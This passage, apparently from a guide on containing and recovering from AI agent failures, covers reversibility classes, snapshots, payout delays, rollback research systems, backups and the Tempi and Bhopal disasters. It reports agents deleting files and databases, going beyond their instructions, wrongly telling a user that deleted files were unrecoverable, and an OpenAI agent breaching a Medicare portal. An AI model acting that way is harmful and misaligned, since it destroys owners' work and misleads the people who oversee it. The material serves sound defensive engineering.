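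| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Book a courier who charges €5 for cancellation |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Pay a refund that reaches the customer at once |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Never act alone | E-mail the customer list to a stranger |

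An immediate refund belongs in R3 because the shop can get the money back only if the customer cooperates or the payment company steps in. Under the suggested rule, the agent would have to ask before every refund, so the agent would be of little use to the shop. If refunds instead wait first in a queue that the shop controls, and nobody has told the customer yet, the shop can cancel them and restore the earlier state exactly, which moves them to R1.

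Zhai and colleagues argue that owners can lower the cost of reversing an agent's actions only by changing its tools or delaying the irreversible steps. Once the agent has sent an e-mail or settled a payment, a better model or plan cannot lower that cost. The paper presents this as a proved result, although the proof follows almost directly from how the paper defines its classes.

An action's class can depend on details that its name does not reveal. Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari did not, and none of the three restored text from a rich-text editor. An agent that closes a tab may therefore destroy an hour of somebody's writing or nothing, depending on the browser and the type of editor. Because of this uncertainty, Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any tool it does not recognise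 as R4.

The classes also don't measure how much harm an action could do. Setting the wrong price on every product could cost the business a lot of money within hours, even though the prices are easy to correct. Telling a stranger one customer's order number is irreversible but fairly harmless. The owner still needs the worst-case estimate from the inventory.

### How many tools are irreversible?

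Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They put 62.1 per cent of the tools in R0 and 21.5 per cent in R4. Most of the R0 tools only read information. Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 (57 per cent) were in R4.

The protocol lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive, among other things. Waghmare and Sufi translated these annotations into their own classes for the 481 tools where they could make the comparison, and the result differed from their own label for 118. The annotations were more cautious than their labels in 85 cases and less cautious in 33. Ten tools that they considered irreversible were annotated as read-only. Some disagreement was inevitable because the annotations cannot mark an action as compensable.

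These figures depend on labels that nobody has checked independently. The authors drafted them with the help of AI. One of the two authors, Sufi, then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed in batches. Only 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the original labels. Another 67 put the tool in a less reversible class, and six put it in a more reversible one. If the review is more accurate than the original labels, more than 21.5 per cent of the tools are irreversible, but the review is too weak to establish this. The 20 servers are also not a random sample of the tools that agents use.

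Classifying tools this way lets an agent make restorable changes without asking, but it did not reduce approval prompts when Waghmare and Sufi tested it on 1,209 recorded runs in which nobody was attacking the agent. Their system, which also checked for private data leaving, would have produced 1,904 prompts, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that asked before every change. Few of the changes were restorable, so an owner who wants fewer prompts has to make more of the tools reversible.

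### Snapshots, soft deletes and staged changes

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. The system takes a snapshot and confirms that it is complete before letting the agent act. If the result is wrong, the owner can restore the snapshot. Without the confirmation, a copy could fail unnoticed and leave the owner with nothing to restore. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the software blocked the agent's edit whenever it could not save the earlier version. The agent must also be unable to delete the snapshot, which is one reason to store backups separately.

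Soft delete keeps data recoverable after the agent deletes it. Suppose the shop's agent needed to delete customer records. The deletion tool could write the date into a column called "deleted", and the shop's other programs would skip any record with a date in it. After 30 days, a separate program with its own credential would erase those records for good. Until then, an employee could restore all 200,000 records by clearing the column. This works only if every method of deletion is covered, and Railway's 48-hour delay did not cover the method that PocketOS's agent used. Soft delete also doesn't protect against overwriting, so the shop would have to keep earlier versions of each record as well.

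When an agent stages its changes, it makes them on a copy, and the live system doesn't change until someone applies them. If the agent is updating 500 prices, it can produce a list of old and new prices. A program can reject any price that has fallen by more than half, and an employee can review the rest. The main drawback is that the copy goes out of date. If an employee corrects a live price while the list is waiting, applying the list could undo the correction, so the tool should first check that each old price still matches the live price.

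Some systems offer a dry run, which reports what a command would do without doing it. A dry run catches commands that the system would reject or that would affect the wrong files. It can't show, for example, how customers will react to a new price.

### Delaying payments and messages

Snapshots and staging can't help once money or information has reached somebody outside the shop, but the shop can delay sending it. The agent's refund tool puts each payout in a queue, and a separate program sends it to the payment company after a set time. If staff stop the agent, they also stop that program and review the queued payouts.

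Suppose the shop can cancel 90 per cent of the wrong refunds this way. The share not undone falls from 1 to 0.1, which cuts the loss from €4,000 to 100 × 1 × €40 × 0.1 = €400.

The length of delay needed depends on how quickly staff can stop the agent. If wrong refunds enter the queue at a steady rate, the share that staff can still cancel is the length of the delay divided by the time until they stop the agent. If they stop it after an hour, a 54-minute delay lets them cancel 90 per cent, because only the refunds from the first six minutes have left the queue. If they take four hours, the same delay lets them cancel only 22.5 per cent, and the shop loses €12,400 of the €16,000.

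A delay should therefore be longer than the time it takes to notice a fault. A 24-hour delay would save all the money in both cases. But if the agent failed on a Friday evening and nobody looked until 60 hours later, more than half of the refunds would already have been paid. The shop could avoid this by counting only the hours when somebody is on duty toward the delay, though honest customers who complained on a Friday would then wait until the next week for their money.

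The shop should also delay the message to the customer, which the tool can send when the money leaves. If the agent tells a customer at once that €40 is on its way, cancelling the payout breaks a promise and no longer restores the earlier state.

A delay works less well for a message that contains private data than for a refund. Somebody can catch the mistake during the delay, but once the message is sent, no part of the disclosure can be undone. An employee would also have to read the waiting messages to find the bad one, whereas people tend to notice wrong refunds because there are many of them.

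### Undoing a task that has several steps

Many tasks need several actions in different systems, and a failure partway through leaves only some of them done. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a way to handle this in databases. The designer splits a long task into steps and gives each step a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

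When a customer wants to exchange a pair of shoes, the shop's agent might do the following.

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve the new pair | Release it |
| 2 | Book a courier to collect the old pair | Cancel for €5 |
| 3 | Refund the difference in price | None that the shop controls |

If the refund fails, the agent cancels the courier and then releases the shoes. The refund comes last because the shop can't easily reverse it. If it came first and no courier was available, the shop would have paid for an exchange that never took place.

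Sagas have weaknesses. Other customers can't buy the reserved pair while the task is running, even if the saga later releases it. A compensating action can also fail, for instance if the courier has already set off, and then an employee has to fix the problem. A language model can write the compensating actions when it plans a task, as in the SagaLLM system, but somebody should test them before the agent relies on them.

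*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an undo function helps. STRATUS is a group of AI agents that repair faults in cloud systems. One agent detects the fault, another diagnoses it, a third tries to repair it, and a fourth undoes failed repairs. The system permits only actions it can undo. When the repair agent tries to delete a file, for example, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead.

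Each attempted repair works as follows:

1. STRATUS records the state of the system and calculates a severity score from its alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands.
3. STRATUS calculates the score again.
4. If the score is higher than before or the system has crashed, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest. Otherwise the changes stay.

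In one of the paper's examples, a faulty update raises the score from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

Chen and colleagues ran STRATUS on 13 repair problems in a simulated cloud. It solved nine when it could undo a failed repair and try again, three when it could retry but not undo, and two when it had a single attempt. Retrying without undo barely helped, apparently because each failed repair left the system in a worse state for the next attempt. The version with both retries and undo took about 11 times as long as the single attempt.

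The test covered only thirteen problems and measured successful repairs, not harm avoided. The STRATUS paper also proves that a repair can never leave the system with a higher severity score than it had at the start, but the proof assumes that every undo works perfectly, a condition the paper describes as hard to achieve in practice. The score can also rise while the commands are running, which would affect customers on a live system. A change that raises no alert, such as a wrong address in a customer's record, does not affect the score, so STRATUS would keep it.

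### Returning the agent to an earlier point

An agent also has its own state, which is the conversation and tool results it is working from. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves this state and the files in the agent's workspace at every step. If the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier step, write itself a note about what went wrong, and continue from that step.

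The researchers tested the system on 82 long engineering tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2 per cent of them when it could only continue from where it was, and 87.8 per cent when it could go back. The researchers then removed one part of the system at a time.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No return to earlier steps | 62.2% |
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Conversation goes back, files stay changed | 43.9% |
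| Files go back, conversation stays | 65.9% |
| Both go back, but without the note | 51.2% |

Two of the incomplete versions did worse than having no undo. An agent that goes back without restoring its files probably believes they are in an earlier state than they are. An agent that goes back without the note is likely to repeat its mistake. In one task, the agent ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote six test files. When it carried on, it recreated the files but got their contents wrong. When it started over, it had its original files back but lost its finished repairs, and it failed in 26 attempts. Going back to just before the mistake preserved both the original files and the repairs.

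Zhuang and colleagues designed these tasks themselves, and an automatic checker showed the agent which requirement it had failed each time. Most agents in practical use have no such checker. On an existing set of tasks, the gain was smaller, from 78.7 to 83.1 per cent.

Restoring an earlier state may also be useless if the plan itself was wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs and estimated that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. These numbers are rough because they come from an AI model's single reading of each run.

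Few researchers have worked on undo functions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found that only 27 offered any way to roll back. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after the stored information had become corrupted, or what resources it required. The survey covers one part of the field, and its counts are estimates. But it searched specifically for work on rollback and related topics, so it is unlikely to have missed most of that work.

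### Restoring a snapshot can erase later work

Suppose the shop's agent changes 300 delivery addresses by mistake at ten in the morning, and an employee notices at noon. Restoring the database from a snapshot taken at 9.59 would correct the addresses but also delete every order customers had placed since then.

Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem with small text files. An agent edited a file, a colleague then edited it too, and the researchers tried three ways to remove the agent's change. Restoring the whole file always erased the colleague's work. A more careful method restored the file only if nobody had edited it since the agent did. This protected the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake for a person to fix. The best method compared the original, the agent's version and the current version, and removed only the agent's change. It succeeded whenever the two edits were in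 different paragraphs, but left the file unchanged when they were on the same line.

The damage can be hard to notice. In another test, the agent created a database table and somebody added a row to it. Removing the table also deleted the row. The database then matched the snapshot taken before the agent started, so comparing the two would have suggested a perfect recovery. An owner should check separately that the mistake is gone and that other people's later changes are still there.

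It is safer for the shop to reverse the agent's changes one record at a time. The tool would save each old address, and the undo function would restore it only if the current address was still the one the agent had written. If the customer had corrected the address in the meantime, the correction would stay. Waghmare and Sufi tested this kind of update on a small database, and it preserved later edits in every case. They did not test two people writing at the same moment.

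### A restarted agent can pay twice

Restoring a snapshot recovers the shop's own records but not money it has already paid out. If the shop restores its database to a point before a refund, the complaint appears unpaid again, and the agent may pay it a second time. *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how well agents recover from errors, separates restoring a saved state from rerunning the agent, and lets the agent act only after automatic checks have confirmed that the restored values are right. A shop should do the same, and should store its record of completed payments outside anything it rolls back.

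The same thing can happen without a snapshot if the payment company makes a refund but its confirmation gets lost, which looks to the agent like a failure. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated lost confirmations in 12 office tasks with two small language models. The common rule of resending a failed request up to three times led to a repeated action in 53 per cent of trials.

The usual protection, described earlier, is to give each request a unique number. In the two payment tasks, the simple rule had led to double payments in 60 and 35 per cent of trials, and adding the numbers reduced both rates to zero. Across all 12 tasks, however, duplicates fell only from 53 to 45 per cent. Only three of the services checked the numbers, and six had no way of preventing duplicates. Before relying on this protection, an owner should send the same test request twice to see whether the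 service acts on both.

Unlike an ordinary program, which resends a request word for word, a language model writes a new one, as Wang and colleagues point out, and may give it a new number. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *ACRFence* that an agent restored to an earlier point repeated a completed action in all ten trials, while an agent that was not restored never did. The refund tool should therefore create the number itself from the order and the complaint, so that every attempt at the same refund carries the same number.

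### Scoring an action before it happens

Some systems estimate how reversible an action is and block it if the estimate is too low. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), an expert records in advance how each tool's effects can be undone. An action with an exact inverse can score close to 1, an action that can only be compensated scores less, and an irreversible action scores 0. The score for a series of actions is that of its least reversible step. POLAR blocks anything that scores below 0.8.

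In simulated customer service, this rule improved the average task score in only eight of 18 combinations of model and type of business. Several weaker models did better on airline bookings. Stronger models often did worse, and one model's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on retail tasks. Kang and colleagues note that the score measures only completed tasks, so POLAR may have prevented harm that the test did not count. But a shop that has to pay refunds can't block every action that is hard to reverse.

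GuardedAct takes the size of the possible damage into account as well. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, designed it for AI systems that repair online services. The AI proposes several repairs, and GuardedAct tries each on a simulated copy of the system. It then calculates a score called rollback confidence:

RC = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

*B* is the blast radius, which here means the expected disruption to other services, weighted by how much traffic each one carries. *Bmax* is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the current incident. *r* runs from 0 to 1 and describes how easily somebody can reverse that type of repair. GuardedAct uses 0.90 for returning to earlier settings, 0.30 for moving traffic elsewhere, 0.20 for gradually taking a service out of use (draining) and 0.10 for a restart. It carries out a repair automatically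 if RC is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person.

The table shows an invented incident. In the last column, the AI has also proposed draining a service, an action with a blast radius of 2.

| Repair | r | B | RC | RC if every B is ten times larger | RC with the drain added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Move traffic | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
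| Return to earlier settings | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 or more |
| Drain | 0.20 | 2 | – | – | 0.20 |

The formula divides each blast radius by the largest one on the list, so the scores would stay the same if every repair were ten times more disruptive. The scores rank the current options but do not set an absolute limit on harm.

In the last column, the restart is as risky as before, but its score rises from 0.10 to 0.82 because the AI has added a much worse option to the list. GuardedAct would now restart the service without asking anyone. Even a completely irreversible action (*r* = 0) would pass if its blast radius were no more than 40 per cent of the largest on the list.

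Over 500 trials with five kinds of fault, GuardedAct still did much better than letting the AI act directly. The share of healthy services damaged by a repair fell from 25.6 to 5.2 per cent, and the share of successful recoveries rose from 64 to 87.4 per cent. It referred 35 per cent of actions to a person. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduced harm to below 2 per cent, but people then had to decide on 80 per cent of the actions. All the trials used one test application, so they do not show how the score behaves when every available repair is dangerous.

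An owner can correct the formula by replacing *Bmax* with a fixed number, based on the most disruption the business could accept, and sending any action above that number to a person regardless of its score. This requires a measure of harm that is comparable across incidents. The shop can measure harm from refunds in euros, but it has no such measure for disclosed addresses. For that kind of harm, the owner has to decide whether the agent should have the tool at all.

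## Recovering after an agent has done damage

Some failures will get past every cap, delay and undo function. Responding to them belongs to the post-event phase of the Haddon matrix, the phase in which ambulance crews and trauma surgeons work. Before a failure happens, an agent's owner needs to have backups, logs, people who know how to use them, and a way to warn anyone the failure hurts.

### Four deletions with different endings

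In the second half of 2026, the press reported four deletions that began in similar ways but left their victims with very different amounts to rebuild.

| Incident | Lost | Recovered | Where it came from | Who gave the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web project, July | The contents of 22 database tables | Most of the data | Backups and other places that held the same data | The developer, on Reddit |
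| Stock-options software, September | 48,218 project files and their history | Nothing reported | – | The developer, in a Reddit post since removed |
| Television season, October | The finished edit | Not the edit, which editors have to make again | Raw footage | The broadcaster; unnamed sources blamed an AI agent |
| Law professor's notes, November | A year of lecture notes and a syllabus | The lost files | Dropbox, an online file service | The professor, in a public post |

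The television case probably involved no AI agent. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a claim by the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, based on unnamed sources, that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server holding the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The claim spread under headlines such as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a "technical breakdown". According to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), TV4 then investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. That account deserves more weight because a named executive backed it. The case still belongs in the comparison because recovery depends on a working backup whether a person or an agent deletes the files.

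These four cases show in detail why a particular copy helped or failed to help, but anecdotes can't show how often agents delete things or how often backups work. They probably make recovery look rarer than it is, since owners who restore everything quickly seldom make the news. The professor's case became known only because he published it as a warning. Nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the September loss, and the July account also rests on one developer's word.

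### Copies the agent cannot reach

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. While he was at lunch, the agent deleted a year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus. Its message, quoted in PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026), described the files as impossible to restore, but Baude later recovered them through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. An agent can report only on the copies it knows about, so an owner should check for others before accepting that the data is gone.

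Dropbox was useful here because it keeps old versions of files for a limited time. Syncing alone would have copied the deletion to the person's other devices. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, describes that version history as well outside the agent's reach, but notes that nobody has disclosed which interface the agent used. An agent that could control a browser logged in to Dropbox might have been able to erase the old versions too.

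The developer who lost 48,218 files also had a record of old versions, but in the wrong place. He had told Claude Code to make repairs on a copy of his software and leave the original alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the first 10 of 11 jobs went well. The last required the agent to rebuild the copy. Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that the agent found the existing script could not do this and wrote its own to delete the old copy. The copy contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. The script followed them and deleted the live files they led to, about 470 a second for 103 seconds.

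The project used Git, a program that records every change to a set of files. Git keeps that record in a folder inside the project, and the script damaged that folder along with everything else. The index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but it no longer had their contents. The developer admitted he had no current copy on another server. Cross recommends Git, alongside Dropbox, as a way to recover from whatever an agent does. This works only if the history is also stored on another machine, under a login the agent can't use to overwrite it.

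In a July incident, the backup was incomplete. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that a developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to his project's live database and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases. For one kind of comparison, Prisma needs a "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds each time. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the address of the shadow database.

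Prisma then rebuilt the tables from an out-of-date set of instructions. The reset removed users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the old instructions did not include them. The developer recovered most of the data from backups and other sources, but he had to rebuild the site and refill the database. A backup should therefore include the database's contents and a current description of its structure, so that nobody has to work out the structure from memory.

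The television company still had all its raw footage but was missing the work added to it, which amounted to many hundreds of days, according to Örn's report. An owner who checks that the original material is safe can easily overlook the finished product made from it, which may have taken more effort to create.

The shop can avoid most of these problems by having a separate backup program read the database and write a copy to storage that none of the agent's credentials can open. The program should run on its own machine, so that the agent never comes across the backup password in a stray file. PocketOS's customer backups were not separated from the agent in this way. Many storage services can also block all deletions for a fixed period, even by an administrator. With a 30-day period, the shop would still have its copies if the agent obtained an administrator's login.

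### How much work and time the owner can afford to lose

Engineers use two numbers to define what a backup must achieve, and an owner needs to set both to judge whether a backup is good enough. The recovery point objective is the largest amount of recent work the owner is prepared to lose, measured in time. The recovery time objective is the longest the system may stay out of use.

The first number determines how often to make copies:

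Most work lost = time between copies × work done per hour

Suppose the shop takes 100 orders an hour and copies its database every night. If the agent deletes the database just before the next copy, the shop loses 2,400 orders. With hourly copies, it would lose at most 100, plus any that arrived while the last copy was being made. The shop might copy its orders every hour but its product photographs only every week, because the photographs rarely change and it could retake them.

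A recovery target set before agents were in use can become inadequate. With daily backups of a software project, a programmer working alone can lose at most a day's work. If that programmer starts directing ten agents, the same backup schedule may leave ten times as much work exposed.

Frequent copies do not help with damage that people notice late. If the agent altered customers' addresses and nobody noticed for 45 days, every copy from the last 30 days would contain the wrong addresses. The shop should therefore keep some copies for longer than a fault could plausibly stay hidden, for example one from each month of the past year. When it restores the old addresses, it has to merge them with the changes customers have made since.

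The recovery time objective covers more than the time a computer needs to copy data back. Suppose the shop's recovery went like this:

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Somebody notices that the records have gone | 60 |
| The shop reaches an employee who has the backup password | 30 |
| The computer restores the data | 20 |
| Staff check the result and reopen the shop | 40 |

The shop would be closed for two and a half hours and miss 250 orders. Storage that worked twice as fast would shorten the closure by ten minutes, while an alarm that went off within five minutes would shorten it by 55 minutes.

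The television season shows that damage by an agent can cause a long delay even when the material survives. The premiere was planned for 22 November, according to Prada (2026) in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, but TV4 has moved it to 2027, a delay of at least 40 days.

### Finding every affected record

Before repairing anything, the owner has to know what the agent changed. In the September case, the script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files. The developer worked out that 7,332 belonged to the old copy, which the agent was supposed to delete, and that the rest were live. But there was no backup, so the log could not help the developer restore them.

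Logs matter even more when an agent alters records instead of deleting them, because altered records are harder to notice. If the shop in the earlier example relied on complaints to find the 300 altered delivery addresses, it would find only those whose parcels had already gone to the wrong place.

A useful log entry for the shop would contain the following.

| Field | What it allows staff to do |
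|---|---|
| Time and number of the agent's run | Separate the faulty run from normal work |
| Tool and record number | List every record the agent changed or read |
| Old and new values | Reverse each change |
| Result | Distinguish completed actions from refused or failed ones |

If the log recorded only that a database command had run, the shop would have to compare all 200,000 customer records with the latest backup. The comparison would also show corrections that customers had made themselves that day, and an employee would have to separate those from the agent's changes.

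The log should include records the agent read but didn't change. If the agent sends private details to a stranger, nothing in the database changes, so a log of changes would be empty. The shop can use a list of what the agent looked up and what it sent to identify the people to warn.

The agent should be able to add entries to the log but not edit or delete them, so the log needs separate storage, like the backups. The log also creates a privacy risk because it collects old addresses and other personal details in one place. The shop can limit that risk by restricting who can read the log and by erasing entries after a set period, which has to be at least as long as a fault might take to be discovered.

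### Stopping the agent's own repairs

In July the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, then told the developer it had destroyed the database. In September the agent also reported its mistake, addressing the developer by name and asking him to stop and read, but the script had already finished. Both reports gave a person the chance to take over.

An owner can't rely on this. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that was trying to undo an error when it wiped a developer's home directory, the folder that holds a user's personal files, after mistaking it for a temporary backup. An agent that has just misunderstood a system will often repeat the misunderstanding when it tries to repair the damage, and it may have fewer resources than it had before.

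Even a repair that seems harmless can destroy files that could still be recovered. After the September deletion, Reddit users suggested file-recovery programs, which can sometimes find deleted files on a disk, but only until the computer reuses the space. An agent that starts recreating the lost files may write over what remains of the originals.

The system should therefore withdraw the agent's permission to make changes at the first sign of unexpected damage, whether that sign comes from an alarm, an employee or the agent's own report. A control outside the agent has to enforce this rule. Staff need similar restraint in making changes, as Knight Capital's failed repair showed.

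Halting repairs can let damage keep spreading. If the agent has set every price in the shop to €1, customers will keep buying while an employee looks for the backup password. The shop can prepare for this with a fixed emergency action, such as closing the checkout, which requires no judgement about the cause. An undo function tested in advance can also run, because it follows a known procedure. The ban should apply only to repairs that the agent invents on the spot.

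A halted agent can still help with the recovery if it has read-only access to a copy of the data. It could compare the backup with the live records and draft a list of corrections for an employee to check before applying any of them. This could save hours of work, and an error in the list would do no harm unless the employee approved it.

### Telling the people affected

Restoring a database doesn't help a customer who has missed a delivery or whose address was disclosed to a stranger. These customers may be able to protect themselves, but only if they know what happened.

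In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government learned of this only in September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay may have done little harm, but officials could not have known that in June, and for about three months they had no warning from OpenAI to check their systems.

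The case also shows that backups and logs inside one organisation are not enough when an agent affects another organisation's system. The agent's operator had the information about the agent's actions, while the portal's operator had the data and the duty to protect it. A shop's agent could cause the same problem on a smaller scale by damaging a courier company's booking system. The shop's recovery plan should list the outside systems its agent uses and a contact for each, so that staff don't have to look for one during an emergency.

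Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a business has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk to people is high, the business must also tell them directly. Breaches include accidental loss and alteration of personal data as well as disclosure, so an agent that deletes customer records can trigger the duty to notify without leaking anything. A supplier that handles the data for the business must tell the business about a breach without undue delay.

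The 72-hour deadline starts when the business becomes aware of the breach, so poor monitoring can delay the warning for months without breaking the rule. An owner who cares about the customers, and not only about the fine, should also set a target for how quickly the business notices breaches.

Early reports are often wrong, as they were about PocketOS's backups and the Swedish television season. A business should still notify people promptly and state clearly what is uncertain. The European rules allow it to supply information in stages. The shop could tell customers on the first day that a stranger may have their address and order details, and that they should distrust callers who quote those details. It could confirm later whose details were in the message. If the agent may have exposed a supplier's access key, the shop should tell the supplier immediately so that the supplier can replace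 the key before anyone uses it.

The shop also needs a way to send the warning. If the agent has deleted the customer records, staff will not have the e-mail addresses until somebody restores a copy. They will also be unable to send e-mail if they have revoked the agent's login and the shop has no other. Storing a separate login and a recent contact list with the backups would solve both problems.

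## Keeping safeguards in working order

Backups, payout delays and stop switches sit idle most days, so a broken one can go unnoticed until somebody needs it. Engineers call this a hidden failure. The shop's loss figures so far are based on the assumption that every safeguard works when the agent fails, but nobody has checked that they do.

### How a wrongly set switch went unnoticed at Tempi

On 28 February 2023, a passenger train and a freight train collided head-on near Tempi in Greece, killing 57 people. The official account is *Head-on collision between a passenger train and a freight train in Tempi* (2025), by EODASAAM, the Greek body that investigates air and rail accidents.

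The error happened at Larissa station. At about 22:35, the station master set a pair of switches, the movable rails that guide a train from one track to another, so that a local train could cross over. He later set the route for passenger train IC-62, which was heading north with 352 people on board. He did this by hand, one switch at a time, and forgot to set this pair back. The train left at 23:05 on the track that southbound trains normally use. Thirteen minutes later, at about 150 km/h, it collided with a freight train travelling at 90 km/h.

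Lights on the control panel showed the wrong setting from about 22:46, but they were small, and the station master had his back to them whenever he used the radio or telephone. In the hour and a half before the collision he handled or listened to 97 calls, 32 of which overlapped with others. He was alone on the shift and had passed his exams only about a month earlier. After the train left, the panel showed it on the wrong track for little more than a minute. One light in that area had been wrongly showing a train all along, so another would not have looked alarming.

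The drivers could also have caught the mistake. When the station master radioed permission to leave, they should have repeated the order back to him. One of them said "Thank you very much" instead, and the station master did not insist on a repetition. Minutes later they reached the switches, which were set for a track that their orders had not mentioned. They should have stopped and asked, as the driver of the local train had done that evening when he found other switches set wrongly. They drove on, probably because breakdowns often sent trains along the opposite track, as had already happened to them once that night. Both drivers died, so this explanation is an inference.

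The table sorts the missing protections by what was wrong with them. OSE is the state company that runs Greece's railway tracks.

| Group | Protection | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | Remote control of a switch south of the station | An employee had to walk out and set the switch by hand |
| Broken | Relays for drivers' radio messages | Did not work properly, though EODASAAM doubts that this mattered |
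| Never finished | Exit signal for northbound trains | Always red |
| Never finished | Panel display of the track to the north | One section blank, another always showing a train |
| Never finished | Automatic train protection, which can brake a train by itself | Not in operation |
| Available but unused | Automatic route setting | Would have set every switch correctly |
| Available but unused | Repeating orders back | Staff and drivers routinely left it out |
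| Available but unused | Checks of recordings for routes set by hand | OSE announced them in 2022 but never carried them out |

The broken equipment mainly gave the station master more to do, which made an error more likely. Repairing all of it would have reduced his workload, but it would not have added anything that could stop a train on the wrong track. The protections that could have done so were either unfinished or unused.

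To Vima, a Greek newspaper, reports that a 2014 contract to renew the line's signalling and remote control was due to be completed within two years. After eight extensions, the work was still unfinished at the time of the collision. The newspaper quotes the investigation body's chief, Papadimitriou, as saying that the completed work would have prevented the accident. His claim is plausible, but Railway Gazette notes that the official report did not examine the contract, so the claim is not based on the report's analysis.

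The station master knew how to use automatic route setting, since he had used it for the same train on each of the four previous nights. OSE had made it compulsory in December 2022, but staff still set some routes by hand, and new employees saw their colleagues switch between the two methods. If a convenient alternative remains available, even a compulsory safeguard is an active measure in Haddon's sense, because somebody has to choose it every time.

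A safeguard should normally block everything when it is out of order, since a train that stops for no reason is better than one that runs into danger. At Larissa, however, the signal stayed red for so long that every northbound train left on an order to ignore it. Similarly, if a faulty check at the shop refused every refund for a month, staff would get used to approving them all by hand, and would probably keep doing so even when a refusal was justified.

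### Slowing down while a protection is missing

OSE could have made a collision less severe without finishing the signals. According to EODASAAM, international practice would suggest a limit of around 40 km/h for a train that has permission to pass a red signal. OSE had lowered the limit on this line from 200 to 160 km/h because there was no automatic train protection, but it had no rule for adjusting speed to the condition of the signals.

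The two trains approached each other at a combined 240 km/h. If each had been travelling at 40 km/h, the combined speed would have been 80 km/h, and the collision would have released one-ninth as much energy, because energy rises with the square of speed. People could still have died, since the design standard for such coaches covers a collision with an identical stationary train at only 36 km/h. But the drivers would also have had more time to see each other and brake.

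OSE did no preventive maintenance on its signalling and repaired equipment only after it had failed. This can be tolerable when a failure is obvious. On the night of the collision, a level crossing near Larissa jammed with its barriers down and its bells ringing, and residents telephoned the station several times to complain. But a protection that stops working without obvious signs is likely to go unreported. In *Learning from the Tempi accident*, a presentation for the European Union Agency for Railways, Accou (2025) lists as one of the causes that OSE was unaware of any deterioration in its equipment or in how staff performed safety tasks.

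### Four protections out of use at Bhopal

The pesticide plant at Bhopal in India had the protections it needed on paper, but it had taken most of them out of use. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid. The reaction heated the tank, and a safety valve released the gas over the city. HSE's *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, an accident summary from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives about 2,000 deaths within a short period. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) puts the immediate deaths at 3,800 and cites estimates of up to 10,000 in the first few days.

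The conditions in the next table come mainly from the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) and from Broughton.

| Protection | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the liquid cold, so that any reaction is slow | Coolant drained for use elsewhere in the plant |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas | Not running |
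| Flare tower | Burn whatever gas remains | Out of service for about three months, with corroded pipes |
| Water curtain | React with gas in the open air | Corroded, and too small for such a release |

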